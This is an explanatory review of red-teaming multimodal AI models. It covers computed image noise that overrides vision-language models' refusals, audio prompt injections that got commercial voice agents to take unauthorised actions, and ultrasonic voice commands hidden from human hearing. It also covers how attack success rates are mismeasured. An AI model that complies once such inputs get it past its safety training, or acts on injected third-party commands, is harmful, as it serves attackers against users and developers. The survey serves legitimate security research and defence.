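# Red-teaming AI models that take images, audio and text: known attack patterns, expert testing and defences

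## What multimodal models take in, and what red teaming tests

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes more than one kind of input, such as text, images and audio. Most grew out of language models, which produce text one piece at a time. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images, and an audio-language model takes the sound itself, not just a transcript. Some models do both. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that accepts any combination of text, audio, images and video. People use these models to ask about photographs, hold spoken conversations and summarise recordings. Companies also connect them to tools so they can run a search or send an email for the user.

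Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence. Each kind of input gives an attacker another possible way around that training. Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the developer can find and work on its weaknesses.

### From pixels and sound to an answer

Language models compute with numbers, so everything a user supplies must first be converted into numbers. For text, software cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and looks up each token's vector, a row of numbers that the model learned in training. The list has about 250,000 entries in Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, a current Alibaba model for text, images, sound and video, according to *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026).

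Images have no fixed list of tokens like the one used for text, so the model relies on an encoder, which turns an image or sound into numbers the language model can process. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, splits it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a 16 by 16 grid, so 256 vectors represent the whole image. Finally, a projection converts these vectors to the length the language model uses for words.

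From this point the model handles the picture much as it handles text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL models place image vectors in the language model's context in the same way as word vectors, and draw on both while writing an answer token by token. Developers choose how many vectors a model uses per picture. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a component that merges each two-by-two group of image features into one, and *VTCBench* (2025) reports that the same 896-pixel square becomes 784 vectors in that model.

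Sound is processed in a similar way. When someone speaks a four-second sentence to Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, the software first converts the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, or 64,000 numbers in total. It turns these into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses every 16 of the 400 columns into one vector, and a projection again maps the vectors into the space that the words occupy. The language model receives 25 vectors, one for every 160 milliseconds of speech.

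### What a transcript leaves out

Many voice assistants run speech recognition first and then give the transcript to a language model that takes only text, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the move away from cascades to their delay and their loss of non-verbal information in the audio.

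Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, measured what transcripts leave out, using staged calls to voice agents in which the words stayed the same and only the sound changed. The transcripts omitted 35 of 36 second voices, such as a person coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background events, such as a medical monitor beeping while a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off.

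Safety filters that read transcripts miss whatever the transcripts leave out. OpenAI, for example, ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of users' speech and GPT-4o's replies. This can catch a harmful request spoken aloud, but not a danger that lies in the sound, such as a gunshot, a scream, a child's voice or an imitation of a public figure's voice. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) lists all of these as audio risks. The unsafe clips in its test set are all recordings that a transcript-only filter let through but human reviewers judged to break the rules. A transcript also would not reveal a computed change to the sound unless the change altered the transcribed words.

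However, models that take sound directly do not necessarily use everything in it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four such models with cascades, three of which used the same underlying language model as the model they were compared with. On tasks that can be solved from the words alone, one of the four, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade, so the result does not hold for every design. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) locates part of the problem after the encoder. In four audio-language models, the researchers could recover speaking style from the encoder's output with roughly 82% to 85% accuracy, but the models made little use of it in their answers. In Mangla's test, only 11 of 23 systems changed their actions in response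 to the sound more than a cascade did.

### Why pixels and sound samples suit an attacker

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't alter a token slightly and has to swap it for a different one, which a reader will often notice. The brightness of a pixel or the value of a sound sample can change by a tiny amount, and thousands of these changes can add up to a large effect on the model while the picture looks the same.

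To work out how to alter an image, an attacker can use the gradient, a calculation used to train neural networks. In training, the gradient shows which direction to change each number in the network to make a desired output more likely. The attacker picks an output, uses the same calculation to find how each pixel of an input image should change to favour it, changes the pixels slightly and repeats. The result is a perturbation, a change to an image or sound, often small, that is computed to alter what the model does. A perturbation is imperceptible if it is within the range of the senses but people do not notice it. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) attributes the ease of attacks on vision models to the continuity of image inputs, and notes that text requires quite different methods.

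*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks meant to make chatbots produce abusive language, using models that are now long out of date. Against Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid such output, the two text methods succeeded in at most 8% of cases. Computed images succeeded in 100% of cases against every vision-language model in the study. These images started as random noise, so the experiment showed that an attacker could control the output, but it did not test whether a person would notice the changes if a normal photograph were altered in the same way.

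The low figure for text was due more to weak attack methods than to strong models. Carlini and colleagues also built test cases in which they knew a working input existed, and the better of the two methods found one in only 11% of them. They predicted better text attacks, and researchers have since developed some, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Discrete input therefore makes attacks harder but does not reliably prevent them, and the same seems to be true of sound. Some audio-language models convert recordings into discrete tokens, which interrupts the gradient. Chen and colleagues found a way to estimate the gradient across that step, and their altered recordings hijacked all 13 models they tested, with average success rates between 79% and 96%.

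All of this requires the model's internal parameters. Attacks that use them are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. The attacker can use trial and error, or compute an attack on a model whose parameters are public and then try it on the closed one. An attack built on one model is said to transfer if it succeeds against another. Keeping parameters secret therefore gives only limited protection. Chen and colleagues assumed white-box access, reasoning that many companies publish their audio models or closely related ones. Recordings they computed on their own machines got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to take actions that no user had authorised.

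### Red teaming and benchmarks

The 2023 US executive order on AI defined red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and together with the developers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition. Testers may write the inputs by hand, have another AI model generate them, or write some by hand and use a program to produce more from them. The testing counts as red teaming because testers are free to follow up whatever they find.

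A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring method, which researchers run in the same way on every model. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a speech benchmark with 26,372 items. In one of them, a speaker asks how to use a power drill to make holes in a wall, sometimes in an adult's voice and sometimes in a child's. The words are harmless, but GPT-4o-Audio answered all the requests in a child's voice directly, without mentioning the speaker's age. The example shows that a model can fail seriously even when nobody is attacking it.

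Benchmarks allow comparison between models, but they contain only the questions somebody thought to ask. Ahmad and colleagues recommend red teaming above all for new abilities, where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows what a good one would measure. They give the example of GPT-4o's speech, where outside testers found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such a finding an existence proof. It shows that the fault exists, but not how often it occurs. Developers can then write a benchmark to measure its frequency.

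### The user as attacker, and the third party

A threat model describes who is attacking, what they want, what they know and which inputs they can change. Carlini and colleagues set out two that recur throughout research on multimodal models.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gives the model an input that gets it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, Carlini and colleagues asked a chatbot for a vile letter to a neighbour and got a mild, polite one. When they attached a specially computed picture to the same request, the model produced a stream of abuse.

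In the second, the user is honest and the attacker is someone else. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party places in material a model processes for the user. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise an online meeting, unaware that another participant has hidden an instruction in their audio. The assistant might then email private information to that participant. Chen and colleagues list meetings among the realistic settings for such an attack, along with online videos and files that automated assistants fetch on their own.

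A user who attacks the model controls the whole input and doesn't need to hide the attack from anyone. A third party controls only the recording or picture, doesn't know what the user will ask about it, and has to get it past a user who may be listening or looking. These constraints make prompt injection harder to carry out, but it harms a person who did nothing wrong. It can also be harder to detect in the output, because a web search or an email may serve the attacker without breaking any rule about content.

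### How testers score an attack

An attack on a program that only labels photographs succeeds if the label is wrong. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, argues that there is no such clear test for general-purpose models, because they have no single well-defined task to secure.

Researchers use several criteria to decide whether an attack has succeeded. Some count refusals and treat any other reply as a success for the attacker, which overstates the danger when the reply is useless. Others look for harm in the reply itself. Carlini and colleagues searched for words on a list, and found a few replies that contained the abusive phrase but then retracted it as a joke. Larger studies often use a second language model as the judge. When a model can operate tools, testers can check what it did. Mangla compares the tool call, including its details, with the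 correct one, and so needs no judge. OpenAI mostly scored the text of GPT-4o's spoken replies, and acknowledged that this can miss background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice.

The same model's results can differ considerably depending on the criterion used. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a set of written jailbreak prompts in English. It classified 78.4% of them as unsafe when asked, but refused only 17.4% when asked to respond to them. In tests that pair harmless words with a worrying voice, they also keep a separate record of replies that mention the problem but still answer. They count these replies as a sign of awareness, although the same replies would be failures if only refusals counted.

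Red-teaming results are usually summarised by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of requests, on which an attack works by a stated criterion. Rates counted per attempt and per request can differ greatly. Huang and colleagues reported a rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the comparison and explained that the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. An attack that works on 1% of attempts will almost certainly work at least once in 392, so the two rates do not show which method is better.

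Errors by the judge can also create differences that do not exist. Let *a* be the true success rate, *h* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that testers can expect to measure is then

*h* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the first appears to have a rate of 46% and the second 60%. These figures imply that, on the second system, the judge recognises 90% of the real successes but also counts 30% of the failures as successes.

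The choice of requests can distort the measured success rate of an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A helpful answer to any of these requests could still add to the success rate.

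## Image noise, from misread photographs in 2013 to overridden refusals

Researchers first used computed noise against image classifiers, which give a photograph a single label such as "car" or "dog". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a classifier called AlexNet labelled correctly and changed each so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper an ostrich. The researchers had to magnify the changes tenfold to show them to readers.

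They called these inputs adversarial examples. They treated finding one as a search for the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes the classifier assign a given wrong label *l* to *x* + *r*, while every pixel value stays within its valid range. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

### Why the noise must be computed

Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks how much an attacker can achieve within it. The attacker then has to solve this problem:

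maximise *J*(*x* + *δ*), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*.

Here *δ* is the perturbation and *δᵢ* is the change to one value in the image. *J* is the attacker's objective, a number that rises as the model gets closer to the output the attacker wants. The bound *ε* is the most that any one value may change. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each stored value change by up to 8.

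*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple model to explain why a small bound, *ε*, on the change to each input value is enough. The model multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds *ε* to every value with a positive weight and subtracts *ε* from every value with a negative weight. Each change then raises the score, and the total increase is *ε* × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of values.

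An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and each value can change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, changing one value adds at most about 0.0003 to the score, but changing all of them can raise it by about 47.

If the attacker instead changes every value by the same amount but in random directions, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. What remains grows only with the square root of the number of values (388 here) and is typically about 0.12. The computed change is therefore 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. For random noise to move the score by 47, each value would have to change by about 12 times the whole range from black to white, which is impossible, so an attacker has to compute the noise.

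Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast in experiments on handwritten digits. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network got half of them right.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over small distances, because designers choose components that are easy to train. The attacker can therefore use the gradient in place of the weights, moving each value by *ε* in the direction the gradient indicates. This single step changed the label that GoogLeNet, another classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda. Each value moved by no more than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store.

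This account competed with earlier ones. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that random sampling would seldom find, and others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness, and that a method which assumes linearity works well on deep networks. Their evidence is good for the classifiers of the time, but it did not settle the question, which theorists are still studying, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

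An attacker can reuse the same noise on many photographs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns of noise that make a classifier mislabel most photographs they are added to. The patterns also worked well on other networks. Reuse across inputs and transfer across models both became central when researchers turned to models that write text.

### From a wrong label to a harmful answer

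An attacker can at worst make a classifier choose a wrong label from its list, whereas a vision-language model can produce any text. The model also assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an attacker can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence given a particular image. In 2023 two groups of researchers used that probability as the objective *J* and otherwise kept the method used against classifiers. Later researchers also applied this approach to sound.

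Carlini and colleagues designed their noise to control only the first words of the reply, because they had noticed that a model that begins with something harmful tends to continue without further help. They set no real limit on the noise and measured how much each attack needed. LLaVA needed much less than the other models, with an average distortion of 0.86 against 2.5 to 3.9. All these models connect an image encoder to a language model in a broadly similar way, so details of the design matter a good deal. The harmful replies were not always useful. When asked how to get away with murder, the attacked model complied, but the researchers described its advice as rather poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability.

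In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) tried to make one image that would get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. They assumed that the attacker is a user who has the model's parameters. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and computed an image that made the model more likely to write them. They then attached the image to 40 harmful requests, many on subjects the sentences did not cover, such as violent crime. They sampled ten replies to each request and judged them by hand. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies from MiniGPT-4, a small open model.

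| Input attached to the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered panda photograph | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Panda, bound 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Panda, bound 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Panda, bound 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Computed image, no bound | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
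| Computed text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

MiniGPT-4 was already poorly protected. When the picture was an ordinary panda (top row), it complied with about half of the requests for disinformation and violence, so the increase is more informative than the final rate. The sample is small, which may be why a looser bound raised the rate less than a tighter one in two of the categories. Still, every computed image raised the rate in every category.

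Surprisingly, an image computed from insults also made the model help with crimes. Qi and colleagues explain this by comparing the attack to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by adjusting the vectors at the start of its input, without changing its parameters. Image vectors enter the language model alongside word vectors, so an attacker who adjusts the pixels is doing something very similar. In effect, the image adapts the model to producing harmful text in general.

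Computed text worked less well than computed images and took about 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues compared how many possible inputs each gives an attacker. MiniGPT-4 represents a picture with 32 vectors, so they compared a picture with a text of 32 words. Drawn from a dictionary of 10,000 words, such a text has 10^128 possible forms, while a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,507. Like Carlini and colleagues, they thought better text methods might narrow the gap.

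They also tested a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more thorough safety training than the language model inside MiniGPT-4. The model was given 1,225 openings of passages that tend to draw out abusive continuations, and software scored what it wrote. The share of continuations that were toxic in some way rose from 9.2% with no attack to 52.3% with a computed image.

A careful viewer may well see the noise at a bound of 16/255 or more. Its visibility matters mainly when a third party supplies the picture.

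### Whether the images work on models the attacker cannot inspect

These experiments used small models from 2023, but later work has confirmed their main result. An attacker with the parameters of an open vision-language model can nearly always compute an image that overrides its refusals. Researchers disagree about closed models, where the attacker has to compute the image on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers.

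Experience with classifiers suggested that an image made to attack one model would also work on others. In the 2013 experiments, images of digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Qi and colleagues found some transfer among their three models. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic continuations from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which contains the same language model, and from 9% to 18% on LLaVA. These figures favour the attack, because the researchers reported the strongest of four images for each pair of models. An abusive continuation is also a weaker result than a useful answer to a harmful request.

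In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues ran a much larger test with a stricter criterion. They used more than 40 open models, most of them from a family that combines different encoders with different language models, to see whether a shared part helped attacks transfer. They computed images against 30 models individually, and also computed single images against groups of eight. Claude 3 Opus judged whether each reply was both harmful and of practical use to the person asking.

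Every image worked on the models the researchers used to compute it, but almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once did not help the images work on others.

The researchers then made the task easier by using models that had started from identical parameters and differed only in some of their training data. An image computed on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was computed on. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. After three passes through the training data, an image computed after the first pass produced a score of only about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer only by computing an image against eight near-copies of the target, which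 someone attacking a closed commercial model would not normally have, and one variant with a different training procedure resisted even that.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined an earlier paper by Niu and colleagues, who had reported successful transfer between open models. Niu and colleagues counted any reply as a success unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases, so nonsense would count. They also gave no figures for the same requests without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the request from one of the paper's examples without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

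Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their images failed to transfer because the method had too much freedom. The best-known text attack chooses about 20 tokens, which allows at most roughly 10^100 combinations, while their images had about 10^2,000,000 possible forms. With so many options, the method can find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight models together, and has no effect on others. This would also explain why jailbreaking eight models took no longer than jailbreaking one. The researchers do not claim that transfer is impossible, and if they are right, an attacker should get better transfer by restricting what the image can look like.

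*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers a different explanation. In experiments on 16 models from the same family, text jailbreaks did transfer, although image jailbreaks had not. The paper argues that a text attack works on data that all the models share, while an image attack works on internal representations, which are arranged differently in each model. The two explanations are compatible, since a restricted image may have to rely on features that are represented similarly in many models.

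#### The strongest results since 2025

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) apply restrictions of this kind in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their method, UltraBreak, keeps only patterns that still work when the picture is moved, rotated or resized, and it smooths out fine detail. It also rewards replies for having the right meaning rather than exact words. The result is a visible pattern of letter-like shapes rather than small noise on a photograph.

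The researchers computed one image on a single surrogate, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and tried it on five other open models. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 6% without an attack to 52%. An older method that computes an image and a piece of text together reached 70% on the surrogate but only 5% on the other models, which is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. Without the restrictions on the image, the new attack still worked on 63% of requests to the surrogate, but its success on the newer Qwen2.5-VL fell from 36% to 2%. This is good evidence that giving the image too much freedom was at least part of the reason attacks transferred poorly to other models.

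UltraBreak also changes the wording of the request, so the image does not account for all of its success. On LLaVA, the new wording alone succeeded 91% of the time, and adding the image made almost no difference. On Qwen2.5-VL and GLM-4.1V, the wording alone succeeded in about 2% of cases or fewer, but adding the image raised this to 36% and 30%, respectively.

The gains on closed models were smaller. Success rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small, cheap models that were no longer new in 2026. Cui and colleagues also left out the most harmful requests in this part of the study, partly so that the providers would not block them. The average rise of 12 percentage points shows that some transfer to commercial models is possible, but it is weak evidence of how the strongest models would respond to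 the most dangerous requests.

*Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports higher figures for Google's Gemini. Its method, which includes noise computed on open models, succeeded on 38% to 53% of requests, depending on the test set, while a plain attack succeeded on less than 5%. This compares the whole method with the plain attack, so it does not measure how much the noise contributed.

In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that noise worked substantially better against LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL when the surrogate came from the same family as the target. Attackers rarely have such a surrogate for a closed model, so the method combines signals from several surrogates, computes the noise on changing crops of the picture and also alters the text. Lan and colleagues report better results on commercial models than earlier methods. But Mosaic can try each request on the target up to ten times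 and keeps the most harmful reply, so its success rates are not comparable with those of a single attempt.

None of these results isolates the effect of imperceptible noise on a leading closed model's refusals, because the successful attacks also change the text, use a clearly visible pattern, or make repeated attempts. Attackers may also have easier options. In one of Cui and colleagues' tests on open models, pictures showing the request as text succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 71% for UltraBreak, though each request needed a new picture.

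#### Wrong descriptions transfer more easily

Altered pictures can still make models see the wrong thing, which was the original aim of these attacks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that its researchers uploaded to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through the ordinary web interfaces. All three models described a panda as a dog, and described a pizza in terms of elephants and their natural surroundings. These selected examples do not give a success rate, but they show that closed models released in 2026 have the weakness that researchers found in classifiers in 2013. Cui and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, whose title reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They place it among studies of imperceptible changes that steer what models recognise.

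One likely reason for the difference is that image encoders learn to detect similar features. If noise makes several open encoders represent a panda as a dog, it has a fair chance of doing the same to a closed one, and the language model then describes a dog. To override a refusal, the image has to affect how the language model responds to a request, and that depends on how the developer connected the encoder to the language model. The failed transfers support this explanation. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the procedure for training that connection, their images stopped working.

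Adding noise to an image so that a model calls a panda a dog is not a jailbreak, because the model breaks no rule. This attack is more useful to a third party who wants to mislead somebody else's assistant. Reports that noise "fools" current models often leave unclear whether the models misread an image or were jailbroken.

### JaiLIP and small open models

An attack on an open model does not need to transfer from another model, because the attacker can download the target's parameters. For example, *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025), from Florida International University, tested a method of the same name on two open models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Both use Vicuna-13B, a language model from 2023.

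Most earlier attacks set a firm limit on the change to each pixel value. JaiLIP sets no such limit and searches for an image that has a small average difference from the original and also makes harmful text highly probable. The harmful text was again a set of 66 derogatory sentences, and the main test again asked the models to continue passages. The share of continuations that software rated as toxic in some way rose from 33.7% with a clean image to 69.2% with an altered one on BLIP-2, and from 28.0% to 66.4% on MiniGPT-4.

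These effects are large, but most of the increase on BLIP-2 does not depend on the new method, because noise with an ordinary bound of 16/255 already reached 62.8% on that model. The new method had a greater advantage on MiniGPT-4, where noise with the same bound reached 48.5%. But Qi and colleagues had reached 67.2% on MiniGPT-4 in 2023, using a bound of 64/255 and a similar test.

Mia and Amini's own measurements cast doubt on their description of the altered images as imperceptible. On an index of structural similarity, where a higher score means closer to the original, JaiLIP's image scored 0.474 and the image with a bound of 16/255 scored 0.598. A second measure, designed to reflect human perception, also put JaiLIP's image further from the original. So the method got more toxic text partly by changing the image more, and a third party could not rely on such an image going unnoticed.

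Zimmerman (2026) described the work for the university's news service in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, published in June. He writes that JaiLIP images "nearly doubled" the number of harmful responses, which is about right for BLIP-2. In one of his examples, an altered picture of a stoplight got the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. The example comes from a separate experiment in which the researchers computed images from 130 sample replies about transport and asked 150 questions on the subject.

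The experiments don't fully support the article's claim that the kind of small model many businesses use for accounting or customer service has become particularly susceptible. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are research models with weak safeguards, and about a third of their continuations were toxic even with a clean image. The warning does apply to a business that runs an open model and lets strangers send it pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every open model they attacked directly, and models with safety training took no longer to jailbreak than those without it.

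## Voice commands people cannot hear, from 2016

Computed noise in a photograph stays within what people can see, so a careful viewer may notice it. With sound, an attacker can also use frequencies outside the range of human hearing, which is roughly 20 hertz (Hz, or vibrations per second) to 20 kilohertz (kHz). Microphones respond to some sounds above and below that range.

Research on inaudible commands began with voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which at the time converted speech to text and matched the text to a limited set of actions. The attacks still matter for audio-language models because they exploit the microphone, which behaves the same way whatever software receives the recording.

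### Speech that phones could transcribe and people could not

The first step was to make commands that people could hear but not understand. Speech recognisers reduce sound to a small set of features, mainly the dominant frequencies in each short slice. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) kept those features, discarded much of what human listeners use, and rebuilt a sound from what was left. In this black-box attack, they then adjusted the sound by trial and error until people struggled to understand it but Google's recogniser still accepted it.

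Two phones transcribed 60% of the distorted commands correctly, compared with 85% of normal ones. People recruited online understood 41% of the distorted commands and 81% of the normal ones. Results varied widely between commands. The phones accepted the distorted "OK Google" 95% of the time, but only 22% of people understood it. The distorted "Call 911" failed as an attack, because 94% of people understood it and the phones got it right only 40% of the time. Before testing it, the researchers had thought it was unintelligible.

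A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, hid the words much better. Sphinx recognised one computed command in 82 of 100 plays, while people who tried to write down such commands captured the meaning in only one of 377 attempts. But the command took 32 hours to compute, and the loudspeaker was half a metre from the microphone in a quiet room. Anyone nearby would have heard a burst of noise, which might have made them suspicious.

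### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) removed the noise by moving the whole command above 20 kHz, into ultrasound. Phones filter out frequencies above the audible range before they digitise a recording, but this doesn't stop the attack because the microphone and its amplifier change the signal before it reaches the filter.

An ideal microphone would produce an electrical signal exactly proportional to the incoming sound. In a real one the relationship is slightly curved, and the researchers model it as

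*output* = *A* × *s* + *B* × *s*².

Here *s* is the incoming sound at a given moment, and *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the hardware. Engineers call this property nonlinearity. The squared term is normally a small distortion, but it creates frequencies that were not in the original sound.

To use it, the attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength rise and fall with the voice, as AM radio does with radio waves. Suppose the "voice" is a single 1 kHz tone and the carrier is at 25 kHz. With time *t* in milliseconds, the sound is

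*s* = (1 + cos 2π*t*) × cos 50π*t*.

This is the same as three steady tones played together, at 24, 25 and 26 kHz, with the outer two half as strong as the middle one. None of them is audible, and the air carries no sound at 1 kHz.

Squaring multiplies these tones by one another and by themselves. The product of two tones consists of one tone at the difference between their frequencies and another at the sum. The differences here are 1 kHz (25 − 24 and 26 − 25) and 2 kHz (26 − 24), and the sums all lie between 48 and 52 kHz. The low-frequency part of the squared term works out as

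*B* × (¾ + cos 2π*t* + ¼ cos 4π*t*).

The device's filter then removes everything from 24 kHz upwards. This leaves the 1 kHz tone the attacker wanted, a 2 kHz tone a quarter as strong, and a constant. If the attacker uses speech instead of a tone, the same process leaves a recognisable copy of the voice with some weak distortion. The speech recogniser or audio-language model receives what looks like a recording of someone talking, although nobody in the room could have heard it.

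### DolphinAttack

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 16 kinds of device, including phones, a laptop, an Amazon Echo and a car. They assumed the attacker cannot touch the device or get its owner to do anything, but can study another device of the same model and bring a speaker close to the target. The attack worked on nearly all the devices. Inaudible commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated an Audi's navigation system.

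Success depended more on the hardware than on the software. Results with Siri varied widely between iPhone models but were similar on two iPhones of the same model. The greatest distance at which a device accepted a command ranged from 4 centimetres for one iPhone to 175 centimetres for another. The exception was the iPhone 6 Plus, which the researchers could wake from 2 centimetres away but could not get to carry out a command.

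The squared term explains why the range was so short. If the sound reaching the microphone falls to a tenth of its strength, the recovered voice falls to a hundredth. Zhang and colleagues had to play their signals at 125 decibels, measured 10 centimetres from the speaker, which would be painfully loud at audible frequencies. Song and Mittal at Princeton independently developed a similar attack. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports that their attack controlled an Android phone from 3 metres in every trial and an Amazon Echo from 2 metres in 80% of trials.

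### Longer range and ordinary speakers

Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Inaudible Voice Commands*, explained that increasing the power to extend an attack's range eventually makes the command audible. Loudspeakers are nonlinear too, so a speaker driven hard enough squares its own signal and produces the command as audible sound. Roy and colleagues write that the Princeton attack had achieved its range by becoming partly audible.

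They solved this by dividing the command among an array of 61 small ultrasonic speakers. Each speaker distorts only the part it plays, so none reproduces the voice, and the parts combine at the microphone. The sound that still leaked was 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing. The array woke devices half the time at an average distance of 24 feet (7.3 metres), with a maximum of 30 feet (9.1 metres) for a Samsung phone. It worked from outside a house when the windows were open but failed when doors and windows were closed. A survey of such attacks, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), still listed nonlinearity in speakers and in the air as an unsolved limit on range.

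The array was also specialised equipment that somebody had to point at the target. SurfingAttack, published in 2020, sent ultrasound through solid material, so it did not need a clear path through the air, but it still used a special transmitter. *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) describes SurfingAttack and presents an attack that uses the victim's speakers, so attackers need no equipment of their own.

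Ordinary speakers cannot play much above 22 kHz, so NUIT uses the narrow band from 16 to 22 kHz. The attacker hides the signal in an app, a website or an online video. In one version, a phone plays the sound and its own microphone picks it up. In the other, a computer plays a web page's audio and a nearby Alexa device carries out the hidden command, such as unlocking a door. The attacker can be anywhere, but the speaker has to be within a few metres of the microphone.

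An assistant usually answers aloud, which could reveal the attack. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues suggested that an attacker could first order the device to lower its volume. But when the same device plays the attack, lowering the volume also weakens the attack. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem only on Siri devices, where the volume of Siri's replies is separate from that of other audio. They also assumed that nobody is using the target device during the attack, for example because its owner is asleep.

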